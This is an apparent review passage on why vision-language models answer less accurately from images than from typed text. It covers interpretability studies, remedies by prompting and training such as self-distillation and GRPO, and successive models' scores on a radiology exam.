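Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, tested whether models lose accuracy even when they recognize what is in the picture. They used pictures of celebrities, landmarks, paintings and logos, and kept only those whose subject the model could name. They then asked the same factual questions with either the subject's name or its picture. Accuracy fell from 45.3% with the name to 27.6% with the picture for LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 65.6% to 53.4% for the larger LLaVA-1.6-34B,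 and from 47.6% to 43.3% for Qwen2-VL. When asked to name the spouse or parent of the person in the picture, the models often named the person instead, as if they had identified the person but not gone on to answer the question.

To find out when recognition happens, Cohen and colleagues replaced the picture's vectors partway through the network with vectors from a picture of something else. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers, the model named the new entity if the swap came before the middle layers. If the swap came after about layer 20, the model mostly named the original entity. So the identity seems to pass from the picture's positions to the rest of the prompt in the middle layers. This change came at around layer 17 in one related model and layer 24 in another.

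Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, tested 14 VLMs on 1,000 questions each, again using only entities that the VLM could recognize. They compared each VLM with the text-only model it was built from or, if there was none, with the VLM's own answers to typed questions. Eleven did worse with images. LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 28%, against 44% for the text-only model it was built from, and GPT-4o scored 73% with images and 77% with typed questions. Two Gemma 3 models had no gap, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 4 points higher than its text-only model.

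Cohen and colleagues found an 18-point loss in LLaVA-1.5-7B using the same VLM for both the text and image versions, so damage to the parent model's factual knowledge from training on images can't explain the loss. Such damage might affect a comparison between a VLM and its parent, which changes both the input and the model.

#### Evidence that timing matters

Venhoff and colleagues trained probes to identify which of 50 kinds of object a picture showed from the model's activations at the question's text tokens. In three LLaVA models, the probes did badly until the middle-to-late layers. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had little or no gap in factual recall, the probes did well from the first layers. This fits the hypothesis, but it is a correlation across five models. Gemma and Qwen were also trained on far more image data, which could improve factual recall in other ways.

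For each LLaVA model, the researchers took 100 questions that the model had answered wrongly and its text-only parent had answered correctly. They then copied the parent's early-layer activity for the typed name into the LLaVA model. This recovered 35% of the lost accuracy on average, compared with 16% when they inserted the same activity at a random position. Back-patching the picture's own vectors recovered only 13%.

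Moving the late vectors to earlier layers (back-patching) did no better than random patching. This is a problem for the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which late recognition is the only thing wrong. Nikankin and colleagues also found that back-patching did little to improve factual recall.

The 35% figure doesn't prove that timing is the cause either. The copied activity probably included facts that the parent had already retrieved, so it may have supplied the answer without repairing the VLM's own recall. The researchers also inserted it at the position they estimated would most favour the parent's answer, which was correct on all of these questions. Some of the advantage over a random position may come from that choice.

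#### Early recognition without a smaller gap

Cohen and colleagues tested timing more directly. They stopped the language model from updating the picture's vectors from an early layer through layer 20, then checked which entities it could still name. If late recognition causes the gap, the gap should be smaller for these entities than for the rest. It was larger in two versions of LLaVA-MORE with different vision encoders, at 18.2 points versus 15.4 in one and 18.3 versus 17.0 in the other.

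Cohen and colleagues suggest that the identity is available early at the picture's positions but doesn't reach the question's positions until the middle layers. If so, a narrower form of the hypothesis could still hold, in which the delay is in passing the identity on. The probes Venhoff and colleagues used are consistent with this, since they read activity at the question's positions.

Some tests don't separate failure to recognize an entity from failure to recall facts about it. Gemma-3-12B had a 14-point gap in factual recall in the tests by Nikankin and colleagues and no gap in those by Venhoff and colleagues. The two sets of tests used different questions, and only Venhoff and colleagues removed entities that the model couldn't name. Much of the 14-point gap may therefore come from failed recognition.

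Newer models may have little of the late-arrival problem. *GraphSeer* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B on 500 questions from each of two benchmarks. The model named the pictured entity for 35% and 47% of the questions but answered only 6% and 11% correctly from the photo, which *GraphSeer* describes as a gap between recognition and recall. When the question named the entity, the model still answered only 8% and 14% correctly. The text-image gap was therefore just 2 or 3 points, and most failures occurred because the model couldn't supply the fact in either form.

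### Why visual information might arrive late

Shanbhag and colleagues build on this work about pictured entities to propose an explanation for the delay. A vision encoder has already processed the picture when it reaches the language model, so visual tokens start out with much more meaning than a typed word does. In the starting vectors of PaliGemma-3B, a small Google model, the nearest neighbours of a word such as "car" were mostly variants of the same word. They think this difference in what they call "semantic density" is why the model works mainly on the text first and retrieves visual information later.

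They tested this mainly on PaliGemma-3B, which has 18 layers, and repeated some experiments on models with 2 billion and 10 billion parameters. In one experiment, they replaced vectors in the last three layers with vectors from layers 2 to 4. Replacing the text vectors drastically changed the model's predictions, with an average KL divergence of 34.2, while replacing the picture vectors barely changed them (0.20). They conclude that the picture's vectors stay much the same throughout the network.

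Alternatively, the model may already have extracted the necessary information from the picture by the last layers, so changing those vectors would make no difference. Cohen and colleagues found this in LLaVA, which suggests that retrieval happens earlier than Shanbhag and colleagues propose.

The attention results are also hard to interpret. Attention weights determine how much each position draws on the others. The average weight on a text token was between 0.0047 and 0.0061, while the average on a visual token stayed below 0.001 in most layers. But each picture has 1,024 visual tokens. At a weight of 0.0005 each, they would together receive about half of the total attention, so a low average per token doesn't mean that the picture receives little attention overall.

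The most direct test of the density explanation replaced eight visual tokens with similar text tokens from the picture's caption. Attention to those positions rose, especially in late layers. Shanbhag and colleagues infer that the model gives text more attention because text needs more processing. But a word in the middle of image patches might attract attention simply because it is out of place. Inserting unrelated words would help separate the two explanations. The experiment measured only attention, so it doesn't show whether the replacement would make answers more accurate.

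Another intervention did measure output quality. It switched off the attention heads (the components that move information between positions) that focused most on the picture. With 20 heads off, the share of captions that an AI judge rated accurate fell from 83% to 66%. Accuracy on questions about the pictures started at 68%, rose to 72% with five or ten heads off, and was back at 68% with 20 off. With only 100 to 200 samples, the small rise could easily be chance. These heads seem to matter for captions, but there is no sign that losing them hurts question answering.

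Shanbhag and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested their explanation by retraining a model, so it remains a hypothesis about what causes the gap in small VLMs with separate vision encoders.

### VLMs compared with their own vision encoders

If a VLM fails on a picture, the vision encoder may have missed the relevant detail, or the language model may have failed to use it. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) tests this by comparing the VLM's answers on visual tasks with answers computed directly from the encoder's vectors. In one task, a point is marked in one photo and the model must choose the matching point from four in another photo. The direct method picks the point whose vector is most similar to that of the marked point. The VLM receives the same photos with a typed question.

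These are the results with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone:

| Task | Encoder read directly | VLM | VLM with a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the same point in two views | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Match the same part of two similar objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Choose the closer object | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Choose the picture in the same art style | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |

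Three other encoders showed the same pattern. The direct method continued to work on the picture's vectors through most of the network, so the information wasn't lost on the way into the language model either. Fu and colleagues conclude that the language model fails to use visual information available to it. When they gave different parts of the VLM a small amount of extra training on each task, training the language model usually helped most.

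The comparison favours the encoder, because the direct method has the task built in, while the VLM has to work out from the question what to compare and which letter belongs to which point. In the main experiments, the language model also had no training on images, because only the layer connecting it to the encoder was trained on them. Fu and colleagues found similar drops in performance in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, which had more thorough image training, but these are early models.

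*Blinded by Language*, a NeurIPS paper, reports a smaller loss on a more familiar task, object recognition. VLMs were 10% to 15% less accurate at it than their own vision encoders, but considerably better at counting and understanding relations between objects. The paper attributes part of the recognition loss to the test format. A VLM has to write its answer, so it can be marked wrong for not following instructions or using the wrong format even when it has recognized the object.

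Neither study measures a text-image gap, because the tasks have no text versions. But they show that the encoder isn't always the cause of poor accuracy on images.

### Probes for ungrounded answers

A model can also have an image and answer as if it didn't. *Mirage Probes* looks for internal signs of this in Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. An answer alone doesn't show whether the model used the image, so Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues compared each answer with the one the model gave without the image. They labelled an answer ungrounded if both responses gave the same answer in similar wording, and grounded if the model replied, without the image, that it needed one.

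They then reworded questions until the same picture and question produced one answer of each kind. On these pairs, where guessing would score 50%, simple probes identified the right label 57% to 75% of the time. A classifier that saw only the answer's words scored 45% to 67%, and the probe beat it on each test. On the larger set of unpaired answers, however, the word-based classifier beat the simple probes that read each layer's overall activity, so differences in wording can account for much of the probes' success there.

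Another type of probe scored up to 98%, but it may simply have detected requests for the missing picture. The researchers had labelled answers as grounded because they contained such requests, and the probe used the difference between the model's activity with and without the picture, averaged over the words of its answers.

The labels are also uncertain, because a model may use a picture even when it would give the same answer without one.

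Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that a model gives ungrounded answers either by using clues in the text or by forming an internal representation of a picture that isn't there. Their evidence is partly how much the question raises the probability of the correct answer, compared with a prompt that only says "What is the answer?" For Ovis, the question raised this probability on average on MMMU-Pro, a test with many text clues, but lowered it on VQA-RAD, a radiology test. Ovis still gave many ungrounded answers on VQA-RAD, and the probes worked best there. This is consistent with the second mechanism, but the researchers present that mechanism as a hypothesis because they haven't changed the internal activity to see whether the answers change.

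### Whether the embedding gap explains the text-image gap

The embedding gap is the distance between image and text vectors. Van Sprang and colleagues suggest that it may explain why models answer differently when the same text is shown as a picture instead of typed. Using 1,000 pictures and their labels, they measured how often a picture's average vector was closer to its own label's vector than to any other label's. Among the open models in REST, those that scored higher on this measure tended to answer more consistently.

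This score isn't the embedding gap, though. Suppose every picture vector and every word vector has length 1. Now add one extra number to each vector, *k* for pictures and −*k* for words. The similarity *s* between any picture and any word becomes

(*s* − *k*²) / (1 + *k*²)

A larger *s* still gives a larger result, so each picture keeps the same nearest word. But the two groups move further apart as *k* grows. A model could therefore match every picture to its label despite a large embedding gap.

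The correlation could also come from general ability. Stronger models tend to give more consistent answers because they get more questions right in every form, and they may also represent pictures better. Van Sprang and colleagues leave the cause to future work.

Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, changed the embedding gap directly in CLIP and SigLIP, a similar family of models. Nearly all of the separation between the average image vector and the average text vector lay along a single direction. They reduced it in several ways and tested the models on three tasks:

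| Change to the vectors | Classifying images (points) | Matching images and captions | Searching a mix of images and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the average offset along the main direction | −2.1 | −0.069 | +0.132 |
| Remove that direction and rescale to length 1 | −9.1 | −0.143 | +0.122 |
| Subtract the image average from images and the text average from text, then rescale | +2.5 | −0.014 | +0.169 |

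The two search columns use scores from 0 to 1. All three changes improved search in a mixed collection, where the gap otherwise makes the model sort results by whether they are images or text. The effects on classification went in both directions. To classify an image, the model compares its vector *x* with a text vector *t* for each class. Subtracting an offset *b* along the direction *v* gives

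(*x* − *bv*) · *t* = *x* · *t* − *b*(*v* · *t*)

The last term differs from class to class, so the change favours some classes over others. It turned 7.8% of the answers from right to wrong and 5.8% from wrong to right.

These models don't write answers, so the experiments can't settle how the embedding gap affects VLMs that do. But they show that a smaller gap isn't always better, which agrees with the earlier finding by Chowers and colleagues that changing the gap had no consistent effect on accuracy.

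Among VLMs that write answers, Gemma-3-12B is a counterexample to the idea that the gap closes when picture vectors resemble text vectors. Nikankin and colleagues found that its picture vectors closely resembled the equivalent text vectors through most of the network. Yet it correctly named the colour of an object from its place in a row 76.1% of the time when they described the row in words and only 46.0% when they showed it in a picture. Back-patching comes closest to testing the idea in such models. It gives early layers more text-like picture vectors, and this often raises accuracy. But those vectors come from later layers and also carry the results of more processing, so the gain may not come from their resemblance to text. For a cleaner test, Van Sprang and colleagues suggest training a model to make its image and text representations more similar and checking whether its answers become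 more consistent.

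## Attempts to close the gap by prompting and training

On TokenSwap-Bench, Hua and colleagues found an average gap of 10.1 points for reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, and 25.5 points for other models. But many reasoning models are also newer and better in other ways, so the correlation doesn't show that reasoning shrinks the gap. Changing one thing about a model and measuring the gap again is a better test.

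A remedy can narrow the gap without showing what caused it. Telling a model to work step by step might help because the model had been skipping steps, or because writing out the steps makes it copy down the numbers and so read them more carefully. The gap can also shrink because the text score falls, so judging a remedy requires both scores.

### Asking for step-by-step working

Hua and colleagues tested three prompt changes on three models without reasoning training. One asked for step-by-step working, one put three example questions with answers before the real question, and one did both. In the picture version, the examples also contained pictures. These prompts raised accuracy on both versions but didn't reliably shrink the gap. Asking for step-by-step working widened it by about 3 points for Qwen3-VL-4B and narrowed it by about as much for Qwen3-VL-8B.

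A difference in scoring makes such small changes hard to interpret. With the standard prompt, an answer counted as correct if the first or last option letter in it was right, so a rambling answer had two chances to be marked correct. With the step-by-step prompt, only the stated final answer counted.

Alibaba also makes versions of these two models that it trained to reason. Their gaps are 10.9 and 12.0 points, compared with 18.4 and 21.1 for the ordinary versions. Both versions of each model have the same size and design, so comparing them gives better evidence of the effect of reasoning training than the average over all models does, although Alibaba's training may have differed in other ways. Hua and colleagues conclude that shrinking the gap probably requires a change in training.

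The step-by-step request that Sun and colleagues added to pictures of GSM8K problems had a much larger effect, and Qwen3-VL-8B was not the only model to gain:

| Model | Typed, usual prompt | Picture, usual prompt | Picture with the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6% | 30.7% | 87.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0% | 42.5% | 70.6% |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.8% | 8.1% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.5% | 24.8% | 40.4% |
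| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.5% |

The request wasn't added to the typed problems, so the last column can't be used to calculate a new gap. Pixtral-12B would almost certainly have gained on typed problems too. InternVL3-8B gained 28 points even though its answers to the image problems were already long, so the request must have done more than lengthen them. The runs with the request also differed slightly from those without it in rendering and in how the models generated their answers.

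The two studies' results probably conflict because the models fail for different reasons. A model that can read an arithmetic problem but answers without working through it could improve a lot if told to do so. In TokenSwap-Bench, the model has to recognize a pictured gas tank, and if it mistakes the tank for something else, more reasoning may not correct the error.

### Training on the model's own typed solutions

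Sun and colleagues also trained models to treat pictures of text more like typed text. Their method is called self-distillation, because the model learns from its own answers:

1. Give the model typed problems from the training portion of GSM8K or MMLU and save its solutions.
2. Discard every solution with a wrong final answer.
3. Render each remaining problem as a picture and pair it with the model's typed solution.
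4. Train the model to produce that solution, token by token, when it sees only the picture.

They left the vision encoder unchanged and trained the language model with LoRA, a method that adds a small correction to each large matrix of weights:

new weights = *W* + *BA*

*W* stays fixed, and training adjusts only *B* and *A*. Here *B* has 64 columns and *A* has 64 rows, so for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the correction has about 3% as many numbers as *W*. Each run made two passes over about 7,000 examples and took two or three hours on a single GPU.

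| Model | Trained on | Tested on | Typed | Picture | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | GSM8K | GSM8K | 93.6% → 94.1% | 30.7% → 92.7% | 62.9 → 1.4 |
| | GSM8K | MMLU | 78.4% → 75.5% | 71.0% → 72.7% | 7.4 → 2.8 |
| | MMLU | MMLU | 78.4% → 72.2% | 71.0% → 71.7% | 7.4 → 0.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | GSM8K | MMLU | 59.8% → 75.2% | 33.9% → 68.0% | 25.9 → 7.2 |
| | MMLU | MMLU | 59.8% → 73.6% | 33.9% → 72.5% | 25.9 → 1.2 |

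Training on one benchmark also narrowed the gap on another. After training on MMLU, the gap on GSM8K fell from 62.9 to 8.6 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 35.5 to 2.2 points for InternVL3-8B. The gaps on ARC were already small and stayed below about 2 points.

In the third row of the table, Qwen3-VL-8B's gap on MMLU nearly disappeared, but this was not a real success because about 90% of the change came from a 6-point drop in the model's score on typed questions. That score fell even though the model's answers to these questions grew from an average of 39 words to 262. Some answers may have hit the 1,024-token limit before reaching a conclusion.

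Sun and colleagues see the method's success as evidence that the models had been answering without writing out their reasoning. This fits Qwen3-VL-8B, whose average answer to a picture on GSM8K grew from 4 words to 110, but not InternVL3-8B. Training on MMLU closed almost all of InternVL3-8B's 35-point gap on GSM8K but barely lengthened its answers to the pictures, from an average of 142 words to 150. The training must have improved something else, such as how accurately the model read the problem or how well it reasoned.

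The researchers also varied which parts of Qwen3-VL-8B they trained on GSM8K. Training only the language model raised the picture score to 92.7%, and training only the vision encoder raised it to 85.3%. Since training either part recovers most of the loss, an improvement from training one part doesn't show that it caused the loss. The vision encoder might learn to produce vectors that the language model handles better, or the language model might learn to handle the existing vectors.

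In another comparison, keeping the solutions with wrong answers lowered the picture score by only 1.3 points. The researchers suggest that the structure of the reasoning matters more than its correctness. But Qwen3-VL-8B solves about 94% of typed GSM8K problems, so the unfiltered set probably contained few wrong solutions. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

### Training with pictures in place of words

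Hua and colleagues used their word-swapping method to make training data from Magpie-Pro, a collection of typed requests and responses. They replaced words in the requests with generated pictures and left the responses unchanged. This produced 116,722 examples with an average of 1.75 pictures each.

The researchers started with the pretrained version of Qwen2-VL-7B, before Alibaba trained it to follow instructions, and used the Magpie-Pro examples with words replaced by pictures in two ways. In post-training, they mixed these examples with LLaVA data, a public set of instructions and answers about images. In pre-training, they removed the responses, continued the model's general training on the requests, and then trained it on the LLaVA data alone. The baseline model received only the LLaVA data. A control model received the same Magpie-Pro examples with no words replaced, to separate the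 effect of the pictures from that of extra training. The researchers kept the vision encoder fixed during post-training.

| Model | Extra post-training data | Gap on TokenSwap-Bench (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 23.2 |
| | Typed examples | 26.8 |
| | Same examples with pictures | 16.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | None | 30.3 |
| | Typed examples | 32.4 |
| | Same examples with pictures | 23.0 |

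Pre-training on the data produced a similar reduction. So did replacing the generated pictures with ones from an existing collection, which suggests that the models weren't just learning the style of one image generator.

The improvement came from questions with pictures. InternVL3-8B, trained on only 12% of the examples, rose from 43.8% to 51.8% on those questions, while its score on typed questions stayed at about 74% or 75%.

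Hua and colleagues emphasize that the gap for Qwen2-VL-7B fell from 26.8 to 16.7 points, but the 26.8 comes from a control whose gap had grown. Compared with the baseline, the picture training reduced the gap by 6.5 points, or 28%. Most of the gap remained, even though the model had trained on over 100,000 examples in the same format as the test.

### Training on number puzzles

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on pictures of 5,000 CrossMath puzzles, none of which appeared in the test. They first had a larger model, Qwen3-VL-Max, solve the puzzles from typed tables and write out its reasoning. They then trained Qwen3.5-9B, again with LoRA, to produce these solutions from the pictures. They kept solutions with wrong answers because this stage was meant to teach the model an orderly way of working.

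The second stage used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method in which the model tries each problem several times and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. Xu and colleagues used four attempts per puzzle. If one earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the average is 0.25, so training makes the rewarded attempt more likely and the other three less likely. If all four earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the comparison.

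Xu and colleagues gave more credit for blanks that take more steps to reach:

reward = (sum of weights of correct blanks) / (sum of all weights)

Suppose a puzzle has three blanks with weights of 1, 2 and 3. Filling in only the easiest earns 1/6 of the full reward, while filling in only the hardest earns 1/2.

| Qwen3.5-9B | Blanks: picture | Blanks: typed | Whole puzzles: picture | Whole puzzles: typed |
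|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.3% | 73.4% | 3.2% | 44.0% |
| After both stages | 62.3% | 87.4% | 50.4% | 76.4% |

Training halved the gap on individual blanks, from 50 points to 25, and reduced the gap on whole puzzles from 41 points to 26. The first stage produced most of the gain on pictures, raising accuracy to 59.5% on blanks and 48.5% on whole puzzles.

The model trained only on images, yet its score on the text versions rose by 14 points for individual blanks and 32 points for whole puzzles. So it also learned something about solving the puzzles in any form. This may have been only how to finish an answer, since small models had often repeated themselves until they hit the length limit.

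Training a model to produce a puzzle's written solution from a picture also gives it practice reading the grid, because the solution contains the puzzle's numbers. Such training could therefore help even if misreading were the main problem, contrary to Xu and colleagues' argument that it would have been futile. The same applies to self-distillation on pictures of arithmetic problems.

### Whether the gains reach other images

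Most of these improvements are on tests that look like the training data. The gains from self-distillation carried over from arithmetic to general knowledge, but both tests used black type on a white canvas, and a model that had only adapted to that format would improve on both.

Sun and colleagues used MMMU-Pro to check whether the models had lost other abilities. Its questions come with diagrams, photographs and other images, and are either typed or shown together with the image in a single picture. In the single-picture setting, no score changed by more than 1.3 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. With typed questions, InternVL3-8B improved by 6 or 7 points. It had also started writing longer answers, so it may have improved by reasoning more about the question. MMMU-Pro has no text-only version with the same information, so it can't show whether the gap on these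 questions shrank.

Training on swapped words barely changed how well the models answered ordinary questions about images on three standard tests. Scores stayed within 0.3 points of the baseline on GQA and 0.8 points on TextVQA, and were also similar on MME.

Hua and colleagues also tested transfer between pictures of things and pictures of words. Training on pictures of things raised accuracy at reading words in photographs from 90.0% to 92.0%, which is most of the gain from training on pictures of words (92.7%). Training on pictures of words, however, slightly lowered accuracy on TokenSwap-Bench. The word-reading dataset has only 2,000 training pictures, which may explain why training on it didn't help more widely.

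Training on CrossMath raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy by 39 points on CrossMath blanks shown as pictures, but by only 2.5 points on MathVerse, a test of maths problems with diagrams, and 1.4 points on MMMU.

#### A control with typed problems

*Seeing Isn't Enough* provides the best evidence of wider gains. It introduces TIGER, which trains a model on maths problems it solves when they are typed but fails when they are rendered as pictures. The researchers trained four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters in several ways. One was to have each model imitate its own solutions to the typed problems, much as in self-distillation. Another was to run GRPO on the pictures, rewarding correct answers and adherence to the required format. As a control, they also ran GRPO on the same problems in typed form.

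These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B. The last three tests contain diagrams and other images that the training didn't include:

| Training | MATH-500 as pictures | MathVerse | MathVision | EMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 54.5% | 51.2% | 30.6% |
| Imitating its typed solutions | 77.1% | 60.8% | 48.5% | 24.1% |
| GRPO on typed problems | 79.3% | 57.5% | 51.8% | 34.8% |
| GRPO on pictures | 82.4% | 65.8% | 55.3% | 36.3% |

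Imitation raised scores on pictures of text and on MathVerse but lowered them on the other two tests. Self-distillation could also lower some scores, but Sun and colleagues didn't test it on these benchmarks. The two studies used different problems and trained different parts of the model, so the result may not carry over.

GRPO on pictures helped on all four. It added an average of 3.8 points across the four models and four tests with real images (the three in the table and MathVista), while GRPO on typed problems added 1.8. Nearly half of the gain therefore didn't require pictures in training. The rest suggests that practice with pictures of text teaches something that carries over to diagrams. The same training also added 0.6 to 4.1 points on four broader tests covering charts, general image questions, college subjects and spatial relations in homes.

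The results don't show how much TIGER shrinks the gap. After training, Qwen3-VL-8B scored higher on pictures of MATH-500 problems than the 75.5% it had scored on the typed problems before training. But training may also have raised its score on the typed problems, and the gap after training depends on that new score.

*X-Reasoner* (2025) also found that training on text alone can improve performance on images. Its model beat the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B on image tests, even after the researchers removed questions that could be solved without the image. A model can improve on images and still have a wider gap if it improves more on text, so this result is compatible with the finding that typed examples widened the gap on TokenSwap-Bench. The training also differed. *X-Reasoner* taught reasoning, while Magpie-Pro consists of general requests such as writing an article about meditation.

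### An unused ability or a learned format

The evidence strongly suggests that Qwen3-VL-8B already had the ability to solve arithmetic problems shown as pictures but didn't use it. Adding a single sentence to the prompt recovered most of the performance lost on images, and neither that sentence nor a few hours of training is likely to have taught the model arithmetic.

Models don't always learn this quickly. *TraVLR* (2021) trained earlier models on reasoning tasks using either pictures or captions, then tested them on the other. They scored no better than chance, even after training on 200 examples of the new form. Self-distillation used 7,000 examples, so the comparison is only rough, but the result shows that models can learn a task in one form without being able to do it in the other.

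Quick gains are consistent with two explanations for why the ability went unused. The model may skip step-by-step working when it is given pictures, or its training may have included too few pages of this kind. To separate the two, researchers could train a model to give short answers to pictures of text, with no working, and then test it on new arithmetic problems. If unfamiliar pages were the problem, this training should still improve its results. Training on one font and layout and testing on very different ones would show how much the model had learned about a particular format.

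TIGER's results count against a purely format-based explanation, because some of the gains carried over to real diagrams. They also suggest that the training improved more than reading. Qwen3-VL-8B transcribed 484 of 500 pictures correctly both before and after training, but its wrong answers on those pictures fell from 133 to 77. Inserting the trained model's picture vectors into the original model raised accuracy from 70.9% to 75.2%, or about 4 of the 11.5 points that training had added. Part of the improvement therefore lies in how the model represents the picture. This would fit the idea that useful visual information normally arrives too late, but the test didn't measure timing, and the new vectors could help for other reasons.

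Pictures of things and number grids seem harder to handle than pictures of text. Training on examples in the test's format left about 70% of the gap on TokenSwap-Bench and half on CrossMath blanks. Some of the remaining gap may come from ambiguity in the pictures, which no training can remove. Larger training sets or changes to the vision encoder might narrow the gap further, so these results don't show how small it can get.

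These training experiments all used open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The prompting experiments included a model with 32 billion, but it already did equally well on typed and pictured arithmetic. It's therefore unknown whether the same methods would help large commercial models, some of which still have a gap. *VisTIRA* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 79.9% on 5,000 typed maths problems and 73.9% on pictures of them.

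## Successive models on the same tests

Newer models answer more image questions correctly than older ones, but they also answer more text questions correctly, so higher image scores alone don't show that the text-image gap is shrinking. Even a smaller gap wouldn't show that models had become better at integration.

Comparisons over time also have to use the same questions. Gemini 3 Pro's gap was 12 points on the Chinese and English questions that Liu and colleagues used and 31 points on an American radiology exam, so a trend pieced together from different exams could easily reflect differences between the exams rather than changes in the models.

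### Three generations on one radiology exam

The American College of Radiology gives trainee radiologists an in-training exam. Three studies tested chatbots released at different times on the 106 multiple-choice questions from the 2022 exam. Payne, Purohit and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 in *Performance of GPT-4 on the American College of Radiology In-training Examination*. Huang, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Advanced in *Comparative Analysis of ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Advanced Performance*. In 2026, Huang and colleagues gave the full exam to five newer chatbots that accept images, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

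| Model | Year of study | Text | Images | Gap (points) | Image errors ÷ text errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2024 | 80.0% | 45.4% | 34.6 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 88.1% | 57.8% | 30.3 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2026 | 90.5% | 60.9% | 29.6 | 4.1 |
| Gemini Advanced | 2025 | 85.7% | 43.8% | 41.9 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2026 | 95.2% | 64.1% | 31.1 | 7.5 |

Image scores rose, and the gap between text and image scores fell by 5 percentage points for OpenAI and 11 for Google. But the ratio of the image error rate to the text error rate, shown in the last column, went up. GPT-4 was 2.7 times as likely to get an image question wrong as a text question, and GPT-5.1 was 4.1 times as likely.

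### Why the verdict depends on the scale

Both trends come from the same scores:

gap = image error rate − text error rate

error ratio = image error rate / text error rate

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.1, the image error rate fell from 54.6% to 39.1% and the text error rate fell from 20.0% to 9.5%. The gap between them narrowed because the image rate fell by 15.5 points and the text rate by only 10.5. But the ratio of image to text errors rose, because text errors fell by more than half and image errors by only a little over a quarter.

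Two other measures also moved in opposite directions. The relative gap, which is the gap divided by text accuracy, fell from 43% for GPT-4 to 33% for GPT-5.1. But the odds of a correct answer on a text question rose from 4.8 to 6.1 times the odds on an image question.

The gap in points gives the number of extra errors per 100 questions, so it is the right measure for someone deciding whether to type a question or upload a picture. It is a poor measure of whether performance on images is catching up with performance on text. If a new model halves both error rates, from 20% to 10% on text and from 54% to 27% on images, the gap halves from 34 points to 17, although the model has improved at the same rate on both. The gap would also close as models approached full marks on both, even if the images caused no difficulty and the image questions were harder for other reasons.

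The error ratio avoids that problem but becomes unstable when a model makes few text errors. GPT-5.1 got only four text questions wrong. With three wrong, its ratio would have been 5.5, and with five, it would have been 3.3. A mistake or two in the answer key would also limit how high the ratio could go, regardless of the model.

### Whether the change is larger than the noise

The exam is too short to establish a change on either scale. If the two models' answers were independent, the 95% margin of error on the 5-point fall in the gap would be about 23 points either way. Chance could also easily produce the rise in the error ratio. The margins are probably somewhat smaller because both models answered the same questions, but calculating them requires each model's answer to each question.

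The 2026 results for the five models that accept images show how wide the intervals are:

| Model | Text (95% interval) | Images (95% interval) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 90.5% (77.9–96.2) | 60.9% (48.7–71.9) | 29.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.2% (84.2–98.7) | 64.1% (51.8–74.7) | 31.1 |
| Microsoft Copilot (GPT-5) | 88.1% (75.0–94.8) | 51.6% (39.6–63.4) | 36.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 90.5% (77.9–96.2) | 50.0% (38.1–61.9) | 40.5 |
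| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% (81.0–97.5) | 46.9% (35.2–58.9) | 46.0 |

The five models' average gap is 36.7 points, slightly more than GPT-4's gap two years earlier. GPT-5.1 is the natural model to compare with GPT-4 because OpenAI made both, but it has the smallest gap of the five. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 were used to represent 2026 instead, the gap would appear to have grown by 11 points. The differences between the five models weren't statistically significant on either text or image questions.

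GPT-4's baseline is more reliable because it comes from a larger test. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reports that GPT-4 Vision was tested on 377 retired questions from the same exam series. The model correctly answered 81.5% of the 195 text questions and 47.8% of the 182 image questions, a gap of 33.7 percentage points.

#### Which questions counted as image questions

The studies don't seem to have sorted the questions in the same way. Both papers by Huang and colleagues count 42 text and 64 image questions. Payne and colleagues report 80.0% on text, which no whole number of correct answers out of 42 can produce. Their results would fit 40 text and 66 image questions, with 32 and 30 correct, for a total of 62 out of 106, which matches their overall score of 58.5%. The 2025 paper by Huang and colleagues reports that GPT-4 answered 34 of 42 text questions and 29 of 64 image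 questions correctly. These add up to 63, one more than the total the paper gives for the same model.

If the later studies simply moved two of the 66 image questions into the text group, GPT-4's gap under their sorting depends on whether it got those two right:

| GPT-4's answers to the two questions | Text | Images | Gap (points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 34 of 42 | 28 of 64 | 37.2 | 3.0 |
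| One right | 33 of 42 | 29 of 64 | 33.3 | 2.6 |
| Both wrong | 32 of 42 | 30 of 64 | 29.3 | 2.2 |

In the last case, the gap didn't shrink between GPT-4 and GPT-5.1. Two questions out of 106 are enough to erase the trend in points, though the error ratio stays below GPT-5.1's 4.1 in every case.

GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 are easier to compare because the same group tested both and counted 42 and 64 questions each time. GPT-5.1 got one more text question and two more image questions right. These differences are much smaller than the variation in a single model's answers between runs. GPT-4o changed 26 of its 106 answers when the researchers gave it the exam again six months later. GPT-4 had changed about as many on a repeat run, with no change in accuracy.

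#### Whether newer models had seen the exam

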